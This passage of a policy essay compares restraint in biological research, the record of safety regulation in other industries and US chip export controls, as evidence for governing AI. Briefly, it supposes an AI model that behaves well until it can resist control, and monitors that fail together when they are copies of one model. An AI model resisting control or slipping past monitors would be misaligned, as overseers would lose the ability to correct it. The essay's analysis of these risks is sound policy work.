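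President Trump ordered another halt in May 2025, and NIH began cutting off support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and suspending other projects. Treatment Action Group, a tuberculosis and HIV advocacy group, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. An NIH official had flagged 172 more. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translation of a report in *Science*, reports that some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. Forty projects were still on hold in September 2026.

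In July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bans federal funding for work likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, if the outcome could seriously harm society. If such an outcome is possible but not likely, a single independent board must review the project before an agency funds it. Universities that receive federal money for life sciences must also report relevant work that others fund. Those that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

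These penalties are heavy for a university but have little effect on a company that never applies for grants. The policy only "strongly encourages" such institutions to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all dangerous work would require new laws. Enforcement is also limited, because the board may audit only up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare their work harmless. Even if every audit exposed every lie, someone who lied once would face at most a 25 percent chance of losing five years' funding, which is an expected loss of 15 months' funding.

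Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall pointed out that researchers often do an experiment because they can't predict what it will produce. Regulators would also struggle to predict the results of AI research, because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather spend money on safer facilities than risk losing work on treatments.

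It is hard to tell how any of these halts affected safety, because pandemics are rare and scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The tuberculosis suspensions do show that, under a vague rule, officials can stop a lot of useful work without stopping much that is dangerous.

### Cloned and edited children

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning humans and asked private laboratories to hold off, but Congress never passed a ban. A binding European agreement against human cloning opened for signature in 1998, and many countries passed their own bans. At the United Nations, almost every government opposed cloning babies, but some, including the United States, insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research. The General Assembly settled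 for a non-binding declaration in 2005.

There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. A company linked to the Raelian religious movement announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence, and Richard Seed never carried out his threat to clone people abroad. Related research continued, and scientists in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018. The bans do not deserve all the credit. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so trying the method on people would have meant many failed pregnancies, and few people wanted a cloned child.

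Editing the genes of embryos had more appeal because it might prevent inherited disease. The child can also pass the edits on. By 2015 a cheap tool called CRISPR had made such editing plausible, and biologists followed the Asilomar pattern of private talks, a published call for restraint and then a conference. In December 2015 the conference organisers declared it irresponsible to create edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed, but they had no power to enforce this. China's guidelines already forbade creating edited babies but carried no criminal penalty.

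In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos to resist HIV. A third edited child was born in 2019. He had forged ethics documents, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans did not publicly warn others. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Since 2021, Chinese criminal law has allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting edited or cloned human embryos. The United States relies on a funding clause, renewed every year since 2015, that stops its drug regulator from considering trials involving edited embryos.

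Nearly every scientist in the field condemned the experiment, but general agreement does little to stop one person who can act alone. Suppose 500 laboratories could edit an embryo and each had an independent 1 percent chance of ignoring the norm. The chance that at least one would ignore it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99 percent. With ten laboratories, it would be about 10 percent. There have been no confirmed births of edited children since 2019, so the prison sentence and the new laws may have deterred others. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025 a Californian company, Preventive, announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

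### Stopping mirror bacteria before they exist

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed sugars, but a mirror bacterium would reverse both. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such an organism and that most antibiotics would not work on it. It could infect people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species that nobody could remove.

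Nobody can make a mirror organism yet. WHO thinks the capability is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries urged that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they believe no one is now trying to make mirror bacteria. ECOticias reports that two American funders have refused to pay for such work and that a UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 also bans federal funding for mirror organisms.

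Scientists disagree about how early to stop. Individual mirror molecules do not pose the same kind of danger as a mirror cell and could make long-lasting drugs, but they could also be used to build such a cell. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. Some scientists would stop before building a mirror ribosome, which would let a cell make its own mirror proteins. Others object to stopping so soon, and *Mirror Life* (2025) points to a debate in *Nature* over whether to restrict even the molecular research. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and pledges from scientists and funders, which could prepare for government regulation of the key technologies.

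The effort to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria is the best example of scientists trying to stop a catastrophe before anyone can cause it, but it hasn't yet been a difficult test. WHO sees few benefits in the bacteria beyond satisfying curiosity, since chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules without them. The gain from haste, *G* in the earlier inequality, is therefore close to zero, so even scientists who care only about their own safety have good reason to stop. A harder test will come if the work becomes cheap enough for a small group, or if a government wants a weapon.

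### Do researchers have to agree with the rules?

Sotala and Yampolskiy expected rules on AI research to fail if researchers privately considered them a nuisance. Nathan and Hyams (2022) offer some evidence on this in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, based on 15 interviews of 30 to 80 minutes. About half the interviewees worked on AI and half on biotechnology, and more than a third were at the top of their fields. Four-fifths worked in the United States and the rest in the European Union. Nathan and Hyams found them through contacts and recommendations, then looked for people who would make the group more varied.

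Many of the scientists interviewed cared most about understanding and building things. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing", and another interviewee thought that most people working on AI capabilities would oppose any governance of their research. Yet the interviewees had plenty of ideas about policy themselves and tended to see their colleagues as indifferent. Either scientists care more about policy than they admit to one another, or the people who agreed to talk were unusual. The interviewees also worried more readily about neighbouring fields than about their own. Nathan and Hyams are concerned that the people best placed to steer a technology early on may be the least interested in doing so.

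Some interviewees thought self-government was unavoidable because only researchers understood the work well enough. But one biologist complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us". Several pointed to a group of companies that make DNA to order and voluntarily check for dangerous sequences. The group covers about 80 percent of orders, so its checks are useful against mistakes but less useful against an attacker, who can buy from another supplier. Interviewees doubted that anything like Asilomar would happen today. One thought biologists had concluded from it that there had never been anything to worry about.

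They explained behaviour mainly by incentives. A microbiologist said that scientists follow the rules because they would otherwise lose their funding. Others noted that high pay for technical work draws talented people away from policy.

The sample is too small to show how common these attitudes are, and Nathan and Hyams asked about opinions instead of checking who obeyed rules. The interviews also predate the recent surge in AI, and the July 2026 letter from AI company employees suggests that hostility to governance may be less common now. The case histories suggest that Sotala and Yampolskiy were only partly right. Tuberculosis researchers stopped work they considered harmless because the government controlled their money, while He Jiankui went ahead although almost all his peers disapproved. Researchers' consent seems to matter most when nobody can cut off their resources, and even then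 it isn't enough if a single defector can do the damage.

### Which case is most like AI

The cases differ in what researchers gave up and in who could stop them:

| Research | Commercial value | Size of the field at the time | Public funding as a lever | Ease of doing it privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High, but several years away | Small in 1974, large by 1980 | Strong at first | Hard at first, then easy |
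| More dangerous viruses | Low | Small | Strong | Possible, but needs costly secure laboratories |
| Human cloning | Low | Very small | Weak | Possible for a skilled clinic, with many failures |
| Heritable editing | Uncertain, perhaps high | Many laboratories had the tools | Weak | Fairly easy |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | Very small | Strong | Very hard for now |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Few developers, but thousands of researchers | Weak | Companies already do most of it |

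Restraint lasted longest where there was little money to make. None of the biological cases combines high commercial value with a lasting halt, as a long AI moratorium would have to. AI also differs from biological research in its military value and in how quickly a result becomes a product. Stopping government grants for frontier research would barely slow companies that pay for their own training runs, so a government would need legal powers or control over something those companies need, such as chips. But only a few developers can do the most advanced work, so a regulator would have fewer potential defectors to watch than in embryo editing.

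Mirror bacteria pose the danger most like losing control of AI, because they could multiply and spread, and no one could recall them. But recombinant DNA research from 1976 onward is the closest parallel to AI overall. Universities and companies were racing to develop valuable products, the rules bound only some of them, and there was constant pressure to relax those rules. NIH could relax them safely because the evidence turned out to be reassuring. AI developers would push for looser rules whatever the evidence showed, so an AI rule should specify in advance which findings would justify loosening it.

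One local rule from the same period covered private work. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments while a panel of ordinary residents studied them. The panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra precautions, and in 1977 the city made the federal guidelines, with some additions, binding on everyone within its limits. Biotechnology companies still came, and Cambridge became one of the industry's main centres.

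## What safety regulation did to speed and safety in other industries

Strict local rules did not keep biotechnology companies out of Cambridge, but one city is weak evidence. Drug makers, airlines and nuclear power companies have worked under heavy safety regulation for decades, and economists have tried to measure how much it slowed them and how much harm it prevented. In most industries, slower development is just a drawback, but in AI it could itself make the technology safer.

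### New drugs after 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused deformities in more than 10,000 babies in 46 countries. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, the United States had only about 17 such births because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve the drug. She relied on a 1938 law that required new drugs to be safe. But about 20,000 American patients had taken thalidomide in an unregulated trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA control over trials on people, made companies prove that a drug worked, and removed the deadline by which the agency had to object to a new drug.

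Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 law, he fitted an equation to the earlier years, predicting new drugs from prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He concluded that patients wasted less money on useless drugs but lost far more from useful ones that never reached the market, a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. He left drug safety to a separate study, so this figure can't show whether the law was worth having.

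*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, objected that Peltzman had attributed to the law everything his equation could not explain. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious even without the law, and researchers might have run out of easy discoveries. Both should also have affected Britain, which did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. From this difference, the paper estimated that regulation multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. The FDA's average approval time also rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

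After 1962, American companies launched a growing share of their discoveries in Britain first, or only there. A strict AI law in one country could likewise push some activity abroad, which is an argument for a common rule.

The fall in new drugs may partly reflect how they were counted. Peltzman used a commercial list, but the FDA's revised records contain only 227 new drugs for 1951 to 1962, or 19 a year, and show a roughly flat trend from 1950 to 1980. Companies spent far more on research over those years, so each drug became much more expensive to develop. The evidence that the law raised the cost of new drugs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it more than halved their supply.

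The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the 1962 law cost lives by keeping beneficial drugs from patients. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". That is good evidence that review can be too slow in an emergency, but strict standards don't cause all of the delay. A regulator with enough staff can work much faster without dropping its tests. Abiri reports that the median review took 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, and has recently taken about 9.9 months.

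### Lighter rules for medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices usually need clinical evidence, and approval costs about $75 million on average. Class II devices need a lighter review that costs about $24 million, while makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their factories. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it left alone or moved later.

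Moving a device from Class III to Class II raised patent filings and applications to the FDA by 140 to 315 percent, though the starting numbers were small. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, put the change at about 15 extra patents a year on a base of eight. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly, and they fell when the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I. Rogers suggests that companies took more care because they could no longer cite compliance with the FDA's rules in court.

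Fiedler doubts the safety result. The FDA's injury database began adding hospital reports in 1991 and manufacturer reports in 1996, and many devices moved to Class I during this period. Comparing injuries before and after the move could therefore partly reflect the change in reporting. The devices the FDA chose for lighter rules also differed from those it kept under strict ones.

Even if Rogers is right, his result gives little support for light rules on frontier AI. He found that easing review early, while engineers are still discovering how a device can fail, can increase risk. Lawsuits improved safety mainly at large companies, because a small company can go bankrupt before paying for all the harm it caused. No AI developer could pay for a global catastrophe, so lawsuits give even the largest developers the same weak incentive to prevent one that they give small companies to prevent harm.

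### Why flying became safer

Air travel has one of the best safety records of any technology, under rules that are nearly worldwide. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum standards for almost every country. The United States adds a penalty by refusing new routes to airlines from countries that fail to supervise them properly. Fortune (2025) and MIT News report estimates by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of how the risk of dying on a commercial flight has changed worldwide:

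| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell almost fortyfold while air traffic grew enormously, so strict safety rules are compatible with rapid growth. It is harder to establish how much of the fall the rules caused. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) linked the largest American gains, in the 1960s and 1970s, to jet aircraft and better air traffic control. Accidents per flight barely changed between 1980 and the mid-1990s, a period of little technological change.

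In the late 1970s, small commuter airlines were at least six times as dangerous as large jet airlines. Their accident rate fell sharply after the government imposed new requirements for pilots, maintenance and safety equipment in 1978. Savage thinks the rate fell mainly because the airlines were also replacing piston-engined planes with turboprops, which went from 23 to 72 percent of the fleet by 1994.

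The effects of rules and technology are hard to separate because rules often spread technology. In *Analyzing aviation safety*, Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013) say that devices that warn pilots that they are nearing the ground have almost eliminated one type of crash in the aircraft that carry them. American regulators made such devices compulsory on large airliners in the 1970s. In *Airlines are Safer than Ever*, Crandall and Winston (2008) questioned whether better regulation explained more recent gains, citing a congressman's complaint about a "cozy relationship" between the regulator and the airlines.

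Airlines must also report accidents and serious incidents, and Oster and colleagues count investigating past accidents as a major contributor to safety. Near misses matter too. In 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, six weeks after a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the government opened a confidential system, run by NASA, that gives crews some protection from punishment when they report their errors. Nobody has isolated the effect of compulsory reporting, partly because better reporting raises the number of recorded incidents even when flying gets safer.

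Regulators can be slow to act on what they learn. According to Claims Journal (2012), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began revising its pilot training rules in 1999. In 2009, a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people, and investigators partly blamed poor training. The journal expected airlines to have until 2019 to comply, 20 years after the FAA began the revision.

Savage also shows how a policy can affect safety outside the industry it targets. When the United States began deregulating airline routes and fares in 1978, it kept its safety rules, but competition increased. He estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year but saved 200 to 300 lives, because cheaper flights drew people out of their cars. Rules that make a relatively safe technology expensive can increase deaths by pushing people towards more dangerous alternatives.

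### Nuclear power

American reactors that opened around 1970 typically took about five years to build, while those that opened in the late 1980s often took more than ten. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, especially for plants still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. But costs fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors. Critics replied that the figures left out interest, which grows when construction is delayed, and that outsiders could not audit the Korean data.

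Safety rules were only one reason American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined plant costs item by item and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which holds in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety requirements explained only part of that increase. Regulators also changed requirements during construction, which forced builders to redo finished work. A strict but stable rule may therefore cost less than a milder one that keeps changing.

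The safety gain is hard to measure because meltdowns are rare. At Three Mile Island, part of the core melted but the containment building held, and researchers have found no clear increase in deaths. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, had no comparable building. About 30 people died within months, with thousands more deaths expected from cancer. The reactors differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that containment was worth its high cost.

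Replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels also kills people. Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by 2009, mostly by reducing air pollution. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its reactors early. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that the coal and other fuels that replaced them caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In Japan, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, which caused more deaths than the accident did.

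These studies measure the effects of shutting plants down, so they are evidence about bans more than about safety standards. They also show why an assessment of a rule should count the harm it causes as well as the harm it prevents. The equivalent harm in AI would come from customers switching from a closely supervised model to a cheaper, untested one.

### Innovation across the economy

Drugs and reactors are unusual products, so some economists have studied how regulation affects ordinary firms. In France, many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used tax and patent records to study firms just below that threshold. These firms were less likely to innovate than others, and their innovation responded less when their export markets grew, presumably because growth would have brought them under the rules.

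The three economists then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules reduced French innovation by about 5 percent, with the loss confined to incremental rather than radical inventions. That is a modest loss for a large body of law, but these were labour rules, which never required anyone to prove a product safe. AI rules that apply above a fixed amount of compute may have a similar problem, since developers could stay just below the threshold as the French firms did.

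One study found a larger effect in software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. The law affected the whole store at once, so they had no good comparison group. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but the fall in new apps is more worrying because some of the apps that were never released would probably have become popular.

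Regulation can also influence what companies invent. Calel and Dechezleprêtre compared European companies covered by the EU's carbon market with similar ones outside it, and found that the market raised low-carbon patenting among covered companies by up to 10 percent without reducing their other patents. This supports the economist Michael Porter's claim that good environmental rules make firms more inventive. The evidence is mixed for his stronger claim that these inventions pay for the cost of compliance. An AI rule that rewarded proof of safety could similarly draw money into safety research, if developers knew how to produce such proof.

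### Who gains from strict rules

Compliance often has a fixed cost, which is easier for a large firm to bear. A $24 million review takes 24 percent of revenue at a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.24 percent at one that earns $10 billion. Consistent with this, Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinationals after the 1962 law. In Rogers's study, small and inexperienced firms increased their innovation most when the FDA eased its rules.

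The GDPR had a similar effect, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and found that they used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the law took effect. The websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018.

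Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it is supposed to control. An advantage for large firms doesn't prove capture, but the Boeing 737 MAX offers better evidence. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima nuclear accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

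The statistical evidence is more mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show off their skill. The prospect of an industry job can therefore make officials softer or tougher, depending on whether future employers want leniency or expertise.

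Regulatory capture is a serious danger for AI because developers know far more about their models than any agency does and can offer agency staff much higher pay. The advantage that regulation gives large firms is less clearly bad. In Gan's race model, takeoff is slower and safer when fewer labs compete, so a rule that kept small developers away from the frontier might reduce the risk of catastrophe while making a few companies more powerful.

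### Does deregulation buy a national advantage?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues against dropping safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he thinks are false: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that the security gained by arriving first outweighs the dangers of careless development.

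Studies of other industries mainly test the second assumption, and they don't support Abiri's view that the conflict between regulation and innovation is "largely illusory". The effects ranged from a loss of about 5 percent of innovation under French labour law to roughly double the cost of a new American drug. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive. He reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and led many small banks to stop offering some kinds of loan.

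Abiri's positive examples are weaker than they look. In Britain's "regulatory sandbox", financial firms try out new products under supervision, and those that took part raised about 15 percent more funding. But a sandbox makes entry easier, so its success is weak evidence about the effects of strict rules. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence about AI, but the 57 percent of institutional investors who named regulatory clarity as the main spur to growth were answering about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. In another of his examples, a mandatory security assessment delayed a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu by about six months. If leads in AI last only months, as he argues in disputing the first assumption, a company could lose its lead during a delay that long.

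Abiri is more persuasive on the third assumption. Rivals soon copy or steal what the leader builds, so a country that skips safety work may gain only a few months before hostile rivals have the same dangerous capabilities. The industry studies can't test this, because a rival's new drug or app rarely threatens anyone's survival.

Cost is a stronger objection to national safety rules than to worldwide ones, because rivals would bear the cost of worldwide rules too.

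### Why rare catastrophes are different

Airlines run tens of millions of flights a year, so a fault that destroys one flight in a million will cause dozens of crashes. Investigators can find the cause and check whether a new rule has removed it. AI developers release far fewer frontier models, so a clean record would be weak evidence that their rules, or a treaty's, were strict enough. If each release carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, there would be a 4 percent chance that 30 in a row went well (0.9³⁰). At a 3 percent risk, that chance would be 40 percent.

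As crashes become rarer, aviation has begun to face the same problem. Oster and colleagues cite Lofquist's point that when nothing happens, nobody knows whether to credit good safety procedures or luck. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* reports a consensus among researchers that accident and incident rates reveal little about which airline is safer. Regulators can study near misses instead, but this works only if the same faults cause both near misses and disasters. An AI model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist control might produce no near misses.

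Public pressure for safety rules often follows a disaster. Congress passed the 1962 drug law because thalidomide had injured thousands of children, and many aviation rules followed particular crashes. Those industries and their regulators survived and could learn from the disasters. People might not be able to recover from losing control of AI, so an effective rule would have to come before the accident that would normally persuade politicians to adopt it. Smaller AI accidents could create some of the public pressure for such a rule, if they happen early enough and resemble the larger danger.

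Nuclear regulators have the most experience with dangers that are too rare to count. Their engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, then combine the figures into the chance of a meltdown. If three safeguards fail independently, each once in 100 emergencies, all three will fail together once in a million. If a single cause can disable them all, the figure could be as high as one in 100. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. AI safeguards could also fail together, particularly if a developer uses copies of one model to monitor each other.

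## Control of AI chips and the means of checking compliance

Regulators can make drug companies and airlines comply because these companies need their permission to operate. No outsider has that power over China's AI developers, but they need chips, and since October 2022 the United States has limited which chips they can buy. These export controls are the nearest thing to a natural experiment in slowing a country's AI development from outside. They also test how well governments can track chips, which most plans for verifying compliance with an AI treaty depend on.

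### What the United States restricted and relaxed

The first controls, announced on 7 October 2022, covered the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The chip controls applied only to chips that could also exchange data with one another very fast, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, began selling China versions with slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to these versions. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip that met the new limits. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted more chip-making equipment.

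The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory had to test samples first.

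In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences, and that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland. Part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was its own choice, because it wants to become independent of foreign chips.

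Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. A new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more processing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear that buyers will pass chips on. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

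### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. By that measure, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI.

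Other measures give different impressions of the gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that the gap had "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 percent in March 2026. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that in October the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model. A month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

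These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. Developers also release models at irregular intervals, so comparing a Chinese model with the American one just above or below it can misstate the lag in either direction. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and measure the time between the lines. None of these methods can include unreleased models.

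The difference in compute is much larger than the difference in scores. Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15 percent. Epoch AI also estimates the compute behind individual models:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
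| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | China | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after its release, with about an eighth of the training compute. This comparison leaves out the compute used for experiments and serving customers, so it understates how much a chip shortage hurts developers.

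### Why the gap is not wider

One explanation is that restricted chips still reach China despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, equivalent to about a million H100s, have ended up there. Its public evidence comes from trade records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap has legitimate causes, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records their first destination, and the category includes ordinary servers. But some shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which suggests AI servers. The records are stronger evidence that many chips reached China than they are for the exact total, and the analysts' firm sells the data behind that total. An earlier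 study by the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, reports another legal route, which involves the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker.

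Efficiency is a second explanation. Carnegie Endowment researchers call Chinese AI developers "incredibly inventive" with far less computing power. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came close to DeepSeek's score with similar compute, so American developers can also get strong results from a small training budget. Unlike their Chinese competitors, they can apply the same techniques to larger runs.

The third is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is appealing when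 chips are scarce because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it many times.

Officials and industry insiders disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in whether China's progress looks borrowed or earned. The documents show that distillation is common in China, but not how far behind Chinese models would be without it. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

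### What nobody can attribute

The seven-month lag does not measure what the controls achieved. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it provides no earlier lag for comparison. The controls also covered all of China at once, so there is no group of similar Chinese developers who could buy chips freely to compare them with. Washington then changed the rules almost every year, and Beijing imposed its own import restrictions.

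It is also impossible to say how much each explanation contributed to China's progress, because the explanations depend on one another. A shortage of chips makes distillation and efficient methods more valuable, so a developer that loses one route will rely more on the others. If the lag does grow to nine months, the cause will again be unclear, because the United States acted against distillation and remote access within the same few months.

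Chinese developers stayed within about a year of the frontier despite four years of leaky chip controls, though the controls probably slowed them somewhat. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

A lead of several months would give American developers some time to work on safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. That is plausible for rules that require tests and reports, but not for a year-long pause.

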